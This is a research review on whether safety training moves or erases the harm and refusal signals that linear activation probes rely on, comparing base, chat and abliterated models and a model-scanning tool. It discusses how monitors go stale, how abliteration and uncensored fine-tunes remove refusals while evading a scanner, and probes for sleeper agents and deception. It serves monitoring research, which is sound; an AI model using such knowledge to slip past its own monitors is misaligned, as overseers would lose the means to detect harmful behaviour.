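# Does safety training erase the internal signals that monitors rely on?

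## Probes, safety training and what it would mean to erase a signal

Developers of large language models use both safety training and monitoring to guard against harmful requests and dishonest behaviour. Safety training is any training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave honestly. Monitoring uses a second system to check the model in use and flag what looks dangerous. Most monitors read text, but an internal monitor reads the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into a reply. Internal monitors need little extra computation, because the model has already done nearly all of it, and at least one large company uses them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites work by Kramár and colleagues that informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini.

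Safety training changes a model's weights, and the weights produce the activations that an internal monitor reads, so every round of training alters the monitor's input. If training erased the internal trace of a harmful request, a developer who relied on both safeguards would have less protection than it seemed. If training only moved the trace, the developer could refit the monitor and lose little. These cases can look identical from the outside, because the existing monitor stops working in both.

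### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

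A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input or of the model's behaviour from these vectors. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts labelled harmful and harmless, runs them through the model, and stores the residual stream at one layer, either at a chosen token or pooled over several. The simplest probe is the direction from one class average to the other:

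$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

A new prompt with activation $x$ gets the score $w \cdot x$. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted such directions $w$ from only 100 prompts per class.

Logistic regression, the other common choice, models the probability of harm as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. It fits the weights $w$ and offset $b$ to make the known labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of means is already the best direction if the scatter within each class is equally wide in every direction. Otherwise, logistic regression can tilt $w$ away from the noisy directions. With either method, the score depends only on the component of $x$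 along $w$. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that an activation can move any distance at right angles to $w$ without changing its score.

A fitted direction also depends on how the researcher sampled the activations. Using the same layer of the same chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one harm direction to the maximum over the prompt's tokens and another to the last token alone, and the two were more than 70 degrees apart. Comparisons of a model before and after training therefore need to use the same layer, token position and pooling, or the measured change in the direction may come from the method.

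Three numbers describe how well a probe works. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. Because most traffic is harmless, the operator also has to keep false alarms rare. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful examples the probe catches when its threshold flags one harmless example in a hundred. Separation, written $d'$, is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes divided by the spread of scores within each class.

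A high AUROC can coexist with low recall at a strict threshold. Two of Llorente-Saguer's fitting methods averaged AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975 across twelve small models, but their recalls at 1% false positives were 0.80 and 0.71. A dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at that false-positive rate. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while recall at 1% false positives uses a single threshold set by the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

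### What safety training optimises

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides a model's training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Safety training mostly uses the first two.

In supervised refusal training, the trainer pairs harmful requests with written refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to each token of the written reply, so training makes those replies more likely.

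Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written reply with a judgement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices, giving answer $y_1$ a probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ of beating $y_2$. The language model $\pi_\theta$ then trains to maximise

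$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term penalizes the model for assigning answers very different probabilities from those assigned by a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was after supervised training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Let $m(y)$ be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference copy gives to it. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the DPO loss is

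$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)$$

This becomes refusal training when $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is a compliant answer. In ordinary adversarial training, people or programs also search for prompts that still get a harmful answer from the model, and the trainer adds those prompts to the training data with the desired reply.

All of these objectives are computed from the probabilities of replies and the rewards for replies, and none includes a term for the residual stream. Even the KL penalty constrains only what the model is likely to write. (Some methods do put activations into the loss or perturb them during training, and their effect on probes needs separate treatment.) Elhage and colleagues point out that in the simplified transformers they analyse, one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get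 a model with identical behaviour. The rotated model would have the same loss under any objective above, but a probe fitted before the rotation could be useless after it.

That argument shows only that training may move the signal. Training changes the existing weights in small steps, and nothing in the loss rewards a wholesale rotation, so how far the activations move has to be measured. There is also reason to expect some harm signal to persist, because a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has to tell them apart somewhere between the request and the first word of the reply. Refusal training rewards that distinction, so it is unlikely to destroy it everywhere. But the distinction could be at a different layer or token from the one the monitor reads, or in a form that no linear probe can detect.

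### Harmfulness, coming refusal and intent

A probe may detect something other than what its builder intended. A well-trained chat model mostly refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe trained to separate the two kinds of prompt could be detecting either the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations by using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. In chat models, a few template tokens stand between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. A post under the same title reports that activations at the request's last token group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the template's last token group by whether the model will accept or refuse it.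 At that later token, a harmful request that the model is about to accept groups with accepted harmless ones. *HARC* (2026) finds that the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also varies with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B it is largest in the late layers.

Refusal training is supposed to change refusals, so a probe for refusal should give a different score to a request the model used to answer and now declines. It would be a mistake for an experiment on erasure to count that change as damage. The probe's score can also drop without any retraining, since Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) work by weakening the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains. Other experiments have causally linked refusal to a single direction in activation space.

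Probes can also target the model's own intent, which may be harmful even when the request is innocent. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) used logistic regression to detect deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B. The probe fired far less on responses unrelated to deception, which the researchers took as a sign that it might partly detect text about deception rather than deception by the model. Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then pursue a harmful goal. It built the probes from generic contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" answers when the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They predicted defection with an AUROC above 0.99.

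If an intent probe stops firing after training, the result is hard to interpret. Successful honesty training leaves less deception to detect, so even a working probe should fire less. The only way to tell an honest model from a broken probe is to find or construct cases where the retrained model does deceive, which becomes harder as the training gets better. Harm probes don't have this problem, because users can still send harmful requests however the model answers them.

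### Frozen and refitted probes

Safety training may leave the signal unchanged, move it, weaken it or erase it. If the signal moves, it either rotates to a new direction or shifts so that every score changes by the same amount. If it weakens, the two classes end up closer together.

Researchers tell these outcomes apart with two tests. The first uses a frozen probe, which is fitted on the earlier version of the model and applied unchanged to the later one, to check whether the existing monitor still works. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures the change as the frozen probe's AUROC on the new model's activations minus its AUROC on the old model's, using the same held-out prompts. A frozen probe that has lost accuracy because the model changed is a stale monitor. The second test uses a refitted probe, which is trained from scratch on the new model's activations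 with the same prompts, layer and token position, to check whether the information is still there. In 42 cases where Duan refitted probes, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost.

An idealised example shows how the tests combine. Suppose the means of the harmful and harmless classes are 4 standard deviations apart, and the activations in each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe $w$ points from the harmless mean to the harmful mean, so $d' = 4$.

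Tsatsos derives the AUROC for this case. The gap between one random harmful score and one random harmless score is normally distributed with mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the chance that the gap is positive is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recall follows the same way. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean leaves 1% of harmless scores above it. Harmful scores centre on $d'$, so the share that clears the threshold is

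$$\text{recall at 1\% false positives} = \Phi(d' - 2.33)$$

With $d' = 4$ these come to 0.998 and 0.95.

Now let training swing the harmful cluster around the harmless one through an angle $\theta$. The clusters are still 4 apart, so a refitted probe points along the new line between them and performs exactly as before. The frozen probe registers only the part of the gap that lies along its old direction, and the scatter along that direction is still 1, so

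$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d' \cos\theta$$

At a rotation of 30 degrees, $d'_{\text{frozen}}$ is 3.46 and the frozen probe's AUROC has barely dropped, though its recall has fallen to 0.87. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction rotated 73 degrees between the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma-3 model. At that angle, the frozen probe catches about one harmful request in eight. The table lists these and other cases.

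| Change in the model | Frozen probe: AUROC | Frozen probe: recall at old threshold | Refitted probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.993 | 0.87 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Rotation by 73° | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| All scores fall by 2 | 0.998 | 0.37 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
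| Harmful requests drift halfway to harmless | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Classes coincide | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A frozen probe gives the same result whether training rotates a signal by 90 degrees or erases it completely. Frozen-probe experiments alone therefore cannot show that training removed a signal, however badly the probe performs.

In the halfway drift, the signal has weakened. Harmful requests now average 2 standard deviations above harmless ones instead of 4. The probe still ranks a harmful request above a harmless one 92% of the time, which many papers would report as a good result, but the old threshold now catches only 37% of harmful requests, down from 95%. Refitting the probe doesn't help, because its direction is still right. A new threshold helps only if the operator accepts more false alarms.

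A uniform fall of 2 in every score produces the same 37% detection rate at the old threshold, but in this case lowering the threshold by 2 fully restores the original performance. The false-positive rate at the old threshold distinguishes the two cases. It drops to nearly zero under a uniform fall, because the harmless scores fall too, but stays at 1% under the halfway drift.

Shire and Kim measured a nearly uniform fall in scores when they moved a frozen harm probe from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct. AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, but at the old threshold recall fell from 0.74 to 0.37 and the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. They also cite an experiment by Varshney on constructed scores, in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift in scores but less than half of the accuracy lost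 to a weakened signal.

An operator can check for a shift without harmful examples. Shire and Kim take the mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ of the updated model's scores on stored harmless prompts, and estimate the new false-positive rate at the old threshold $T$ as $1 - \Phi((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1)$. This check would miss the halfway drift, because the harmless scores don't move in that case.

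Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the harm direction rotates into one where prompts vary a lot for other reasons, even a refitted probe loses separation. If it rotates into one where they vary little, the frozen probe may lose less than the $\cos\theta$ formula predicts. Tsatsos offers $\cos\theta$ only as a reference point, and frozen probes on the reasoning models in that study kept somewhat more of the separation than it implies.

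### When is a signal gone?

Training cannot remove information about harmfulness from the request itself, and a good enough reader could still tell from the text how harmful it is. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the formal point that activations are a fixed function of the input, so they add no information about a label beyond what the input already holds. A successful probe shows that the activations hold this information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

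So a signal can be called erased only at a particular place in the model and for a particular method of reading it. Deletion at a given layer is mechanically possible. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and attention heads that clear parts of the residual stream by writing the negative of their contents. But if a refitted linear probe scores 0.5 at one layer, the distinction may survive at an earlier layer, at another token, or in a non-linear form. The case for erasure would be convincing only if refitted probes, both linear and more flexible, failed across layers and positions despite plenty of labelled data.

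A refitted probe can also score well without detecting harm, because it learns from fresh labels and will use whatever separates the two sets of prompts, including vocabulary. Tsatsos tested for this with XSTest, a set of prompts that puts alarming words in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" against "How can I kill a person?"). A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.73, while probes on four base models reached 0.88 to 0.93, so the probes were picking up something beyond the words. On a second collection of prompts, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. If a harm signal appears to survive training, part of what survived may therefore be the model's record of which words were in the prompt, which there is little reason to expect safety training to change.

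## Comparing released models before and after safety training

Developers of open models often publish both a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat version, which has also gone through instruction tuning and safety training. For many chat models, hobbyists also release an abliterated version, made by editing the refusal direction out of the weights. A researcher can run the same prompts through all three and compare the activations without training a model. This comparison covers safety training as companies do it, at full scale, but the researcher can't control what else changed between the versions.

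Two studies find a strong harm signal both in base models and in the chat models built from them. A third, from Google, finds very little signal in base models and a great deal in most chat models. None of the three supports the idea that safety training erases the signal, but their results differ on whether safety training creates it. This difference matters for monitoring because later fine-tuning might remove a signal that safety training created.

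### Refitted probes work on every version

Llorente-Saguer studied the base, chat and abliterated versions of four small models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer fitted the probes on prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones, then tested each probe on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Of the test prompts, 550 came from three collections not used for fitting. All the models received raw text because base models have no chat template. Each probe used the maximum of each activation coordinate over the prompt's tokens.

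The best fitting method's average AUROC is 0.982 and hardly varies by version, at 0.981 for base models, 0.984 for chat models and 0.982 for abliterated ones. Its recall at 1% false positives is 0.80, 0.81 and 0.78, respectively. By these figures, safety training neither created nor weakened the signal, and removing the refusal direction had little effect on it.

Llorente-Saguer states that the abliterated models match their chat parents to within 0.003 AUROC, but the gap for Qwen2.5 is 0.007. Recall for Qwen2.5 also drops from 0.83 to 0.72, although the confidence intervals overlap. The abliterated version of Llama-3.2 scored slightly better than its parent.

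Tsatsos used larger models and harder prompts. The four base models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the prompts came from XSTest, which uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data, using the average activation over the last eight tokens of raw text as input. In all four families, probes refitted to the chat model did better than probes on the base model. The gain was smallest for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.931 to 0.948, and largest for Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.899 to 0.951. Gains were smaller for the reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training the same base models on text written by its R1 model.

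### How well frozen probes carry over

A developer who has a probe for the base model would like to reuse it on the chat model. Llorente-Saguer tested whether this works by applying each base model's difference-of-means direction to the chat version at the same layer. The table compares the results with those from a direction refitted on the chat model. The last three rows come from an extension to larger Qwen3.5 models.

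| Model | Rotation, base to chat | Refitted probe: AUROC | Base probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: recall at 1% false positives | Base probe: recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.643 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.827 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.751 | 0.175 |
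| Qwen3.5, 2B | 18° | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.870 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 17° | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.907 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 16° | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.893 | 0.875 |

Gemma-3 is the clearest case of a stale monitor among these models. A probe fitted to the base model caught 71% of harmful prompts there, but only 17.5% on the chat model. A probe refitted to the chat model caught 75%, so the signal was still present but had moved. The threshold was already reset to 1% false positives on each model, so recalibrating the old probe would not have helped.

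AUROC fell only to 0.922, which alone would have made the damage look modest. Under Tsatsos's formula, that corresponds to a separation of about 2.0, against 2.9 for the refitted probe, so the frozen probe kept roughly 70% of the available separation. The idealised rule $\cos\theta$ predicts 29% for a rotation of 73 degrees. The difference may be because much of the rotation went into directions in which prompts vary little. Llorente-Saguer does not establish why Gemma-3 differs from the other families. Transfer also fails in the other direction, with the chat model's probe reaching a recall of only 0.18 on the base model. Transfer between the chat and abliterated versions does not have this problem. The chat probe's recall on abliterated Gemma-3 is 0.69, close to the 0.71 of a refitted probe.

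Tsatsos found no comparable failure. Instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 17 to 34 degrees, and distillation rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees. The AUROC of a frozen probe trained on the base model changed by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models and by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models. It stayed close to the base-model level partly because harmful and harmless inputs were easier to separate in the newer models. On the chat models, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.010 to 0.027 lower than that of a probe refitted to the same model.

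The rotation also seems to have little to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the harm direction in every model family. At least up to 35 degrees, the angle of rotation was a poor predictor of how well a probe transferred.

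Tsatsos does not report recall at a strict false-positive rate, which is where a monitor operates. On the Llama-3.2 and 4B Qwen3.5 models, Llorente-Saguer saw this recall drop by 0.07 and 0.09 while AUROC fell by 0.01 or less. Scores can also shift, so that an unchanged threshold produces more false alarms. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the base probes' false-alarm rate rose from 29–42% in the base models to 38–68% in the distilled ones. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025), which Tsatsos cites, likewise found that probes trained on base models often transfer to the instruction-tuned versions.

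### Truthfulness carries over, refusal does not

Whether a probe still works after post-training may depend on what it detects. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared two directions in the same models. The first separates true statements ("The city of Kozhikode is in India") from false ones. They fitted it on five collections of statements and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each collection had been the test set. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the base model classified between 81% and 99% of statements correctly, depending on the collection. It trailed a probe fitted to the chat model by at most 2.3 percentage points and was more accurate on three of the six collections. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

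By contrast, Du and colleagues found a very low cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and the chat model's. They then tested both by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or deleting it, and observing the effect on the model's behavior. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Deleting its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but deleting the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

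The comparison also included a model that the Tülu project trained from the same Llama base using only supervised fine-tuning. That model's refusal direction worked fairly well in Meta's chat model. Deleting it cut refusals of harmful requests to 36%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones to 98%. Although separate teams trained the two models, their refusal directions were more similar to each other than either was to the base model's. This suggests that refusal training tends to build a similar mechanism from a given base, and that supervised fine-tuning is enough to build much of it.

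Steering measures whether a direction controls behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how well a base-model refusal probe would classify prompts in the chat model. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, which gave Du and colleagues fewer refusals to fit a direction to. They chose each direction by searching over layers and token positions, so some of the low similarity could come from different choices in different models. Even so, the contrast fits Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal. A developer who wants a probe to keep working after safety training should probably train it to detect something the base model already represents, such as harmfulness or truth, rather than whether the model is about to refuse, which safety training is meant to change.

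### Google's scanner finds little in base models

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, starts from the opposite premise, that safety training creates the separation between harmful and harmless requests. If so, scanning a downloaded model's activations could reveal whether someone has removed its safety training. Messenger, who works at Google, built AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner) to do this and tried it on 14 models.

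For its main measure, AMS runs 16 pairs of prompts through a model. The prompts in each pair share most of their wording, as in "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and "How do I build a birdhouse at home?". AMS takes the residual stream at the final token and computes the separation $d'$ along the line between the two class averages. It does this for layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the largest value. A model passes if that value is above 3.5, and AMS treats a value below 2 as a sign that safety training is missing.

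Five of the models descend from Llama-3.1-8B, so they are the easiest to compare. Messenger measured compliance on 20 harmful requests. The fourth column gives the AUROC each separation would imply if scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Separation | 95% interval | Implied AUROC | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 | 0.69 | 75% |
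| Dolphin 2.9.4, tuned on data without refusals | 1.38 | 0.46 to 2.39 | 0.84 | 82% |
| Meta's chat model | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Abliterated chat model | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 | 0.99 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" fine-tune of the chat model | 5.45 | 2.36 to 6.08 | 1.00 | 97% |

The smaller Llama-3.2-3B base model had a separation of 0.48, and an earlier Dolphin model had 1.32. *Introducing AMS* (2026), Google's announcement of the tool, treats the low base-model score as confirmation that base models have no safety structure, and says the structure "collapses" when someone removes safety training. The tool's documentation, PyPI's *AMS*, is more careful and acknowledges that base models naturally have weaker safety directions and may therefore fail the scan.

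The Dolphin result is the most useful for judging what safety training adds. Dolphin's makers taught a base model to follow instructions but filtered refusals out of the data, so Dolphin is close to a chat model without safety training. Its separation is far lower than that of Meta's chat model, and the two intervals don't overlap. If the measurement is sound, most of the separation at the final token comes from refusal training, and little comes from learning to follow instructions.

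DarkIdol's separation is almost the same as its parent's and never falls below 4.0 between 20% and 90% of the model's depth, yet it complied fully with 19 of the 20 harmful requests. An earlier version of the paper, *AMS* (2026), suggested mislabelling as one possible explanation for DarkIdol's pass, but the behavioural test ruled that out. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning changed only the last layers or the output probabilities, but did not verify this. An abliterated Gemma-2 model also complied fully despite a separation of 4.54. Across all 14 models, separation was only moderately correlated with compliance (−0.55).

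A scanner fails on these two models, but an internal monitor such as a harm probe would probably still have worked, because both models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while answering nearly all of them. Messenger didn't fit a harm probe to either model.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. AUROC can't exceed 1, while separation has no upper limit, so a fall in separation from 5.67 to 3.33, as in the abliterated Llama, would lower AUROC only from 1.00 to 0.99. Llorente-Saguer could therefore find abliterated models almost unchanged in AUROC while Messenger found one badly weakened, and both could be right. The choice of measure can't explain the disagreement about base models, because a separation of 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, and Llorente-Saguer found at least 0.97 in every base model.

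Tsatsos and Messenger both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's chat version of it, which allows a closer comparison. Their results differ more on how strong the signal is after training than before it. Tsatsos's AUROCs of 0.908 for the base model and 0.948 for the chat model convert to separations of about 1.9 and 2.3, while Messenger's separations are 0.69 and 5.67. For the base model, 1.9 lies well inside Messenger's interval of 0.76 to 2.70. (Messenger's own estimate falls just outside that interval, a sign of how unsteady a measurement from 16 pairs is.) For the chat model, 2.3 is well below the bottom of Messenger's interval.

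Messenger's high scores for chat models must be partly inflated, because AMS fits its direction and measures the separation on the same 32 prompts, then keeps the best layer. A direction with thousands of coordinates can partly fit chance patterns in the sample. Messenger acknowledges an upward bias and gives the example of Llama-3.2-3B's chat version, whose score of 8.37 lies above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. But the same bias should also raise base models' scores, which makes their low values harder to explain.

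Token position is a better candidate for explaining the difference. Llorente-Saguer's probes take the maximum over all tokens, including the word "explosive", so a base model that represents a dangerous word only where it occurs would do well on that test. AMS uses only the final token. Both prompts in a pair end with the same words, so the signal there depends on what the model has carried forward from earlier tokens. A chat model has to begin either refusing or answering at about that point, whereas base models and Dolphin were not trained to refuse.

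Llorente-Saguer found that the effect of deleting a harm direction depends on which tokens the probe reads. In the four chat models, the harm direction at the template's last token is the one that other researchers use as the refusal direction. When Llorente-Saguer deleted it from the activations and refitted the probes, AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at that token, but by at most 0.01 for probes that took the maximum over tokens. Abliteration removes the same kind of direction, so a test based on the maximum over tokens would show little damage from it even if the signal at the last token had weakened a lot. Llorente-Saguer didn't test the abliterated models at the last token.

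Token position can't be the whole explanation either. If the final token held only the coming refusal, DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma-2 would have scored near zero. The final token of a base model can also hold information. Du and colleagues took their truthfulness directions from that token, and the base Llama's probe correctly classified 77% to 97% of statements in collections it had not been trained on.

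The chat template may widen the gap between base and chat models. Adding it raised the average recall of last-token probes from 0.69 to 0.91 in the four chat models Llorente-Saguer tested, and average AUROC from 0.972 to 0.993. The rise in AUROC corresponds to about 0.8 of a standard deviation in separation. Messenger doesn't state in describing the method whether AMS applies the template. If AMS applies it wherever one exists, the scan compares the template's last token in chat models with the request's last token in base models. The effect looks too small to explain a difference of five standard deviations. A missing template is also unlikely to explain the Dolphin models' low scores, because they are chat models too.

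The prompts also differ. AMS's matched pairs give a probe fewer superficial cues than a comparison of AdvBench with Alpaca does. Tsatsos's XSTest results, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 in base models, fall between the two. The choice of layer seems to matter less, since one of the Dolphin models stayed at or below 1.4 at every depth Messenger tried.

The most likely explanation is that base models already represent harmfulness across the tokens of a request, and that safety training makes the model concentrate this information more at the end, where it chooses how to respond. This is an inference from studies that differ in several ways. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would use last-token probes on base models, Dolphin-style models and chat models, with a few hundred held-out prompts, both with and without the template.

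If the account is right, a monitor that probes the final token would benefit most from refusal training and lose most if someone fine-tuned the refusals away. A probe that pools over the whole request should be less sensitive to both changes.

### Do the probes only detect alarming words?

If the probes detect only a prompt's vocabulary, the signal persists after safety training simply because the prompt's words are the same, and a monitor built on it is no better than a keyword filter.

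Tsatsos cites *False Sense of Security* (2026) as direct evidence for this. In that paper, Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words and on phrasing typical of instructions. Simple classifiers based on word counts did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

Llorente-Saguer's data contained such a shortcut. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any probe, but a random direction through the activations still separated the test prompts with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74, which suggests that the two sets differ in other crude ways. The study has no baseline that uses the words alone. It does test whether the probes can tell harmful prompts from harmless XSTest prompts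 with alarming vocabulary, and their average AUROC stayed at or above 0.975. But the harmful prompts in that test came from different collections, with their own style, so a probe could have relied on style.

Tsatsos's comparison with text-only classifiers on XSTest answers this objection best. The strongest of those classifiers used short sequences of characters and had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for single words and 0.51 for prompt length. The probes on the base models beat the strongest classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and beat it on every held-out group of prompts in all four families.

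The advantage shrank when Tsatsos applied the XSTest-trained probes to OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too readily. It contains 1,319 requests that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that are toxic. The table compares the probes with the text-only classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.640 on OR-Bench. The frozen probe's figures are calculated from the changes that Tsatsos reports.

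| Base model | Base probe on base model | Frozen base probe on chat model | Refitted probe on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

The base Llama probe is barely better than counting characters, and their confidence intervals overlap, which partly reproduces Wang and colleagues' negative result. When Tsatsos replaced the alarming-sounding harmless requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998, so a weak probe can look excellent when the harmless prompts are easy to tell from harmful ones.

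The last column is evidence against the view that probes detect only vocabulary. The prompts and the text-only score are the same for the base and chat models, so a probe that detected only vocabulary would have little reason to improve. Yet refitted probes did better on the chat model in three of the four families, and in Llama the margin over the text-only classifier grew from 0.03 to 0.11. Chat training seems to have sharpened the distinction between requests that are dangerous and requests that only sound dangerous, which a well-trained chat model needs in order to refuse the right ones.

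The probes are still not ready for use. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Operators would have to recalibrate such a probe on their own traffic, whether or not the underlying model had changed.

### What released models cannot isolate

Turning a base model into a chat model involves many changes. Meta describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF for Llama-3.1, and both stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse. If the harm signal gets stronger or rotates between the two releases, comparing them doesn't show whether refusal training, RLHF or ordinary instruction tuning caused the change. Dolphin helps a little because its training left out refusals, but its data also differed from Meta's in other ways. Abliteration changes the model much less, but it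 undoes one effect of safety training and can't show how the training produced that effect.

The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of RLHF. Tsatsos tried to include models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, but they were almost identical to the base models. Their activations for a given prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the base probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos rightly draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, because models that have hardly changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. These models also hadn't gone through safety training.

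*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares the four public training stages of OLMo-2-7B: the base model and the versions released after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The test did not involve harm. The model was given a list of names paired with tasks, and a probe was used to identify the task paired with a given name. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.95 with supervised fine-tuning and changed little in the later stages.

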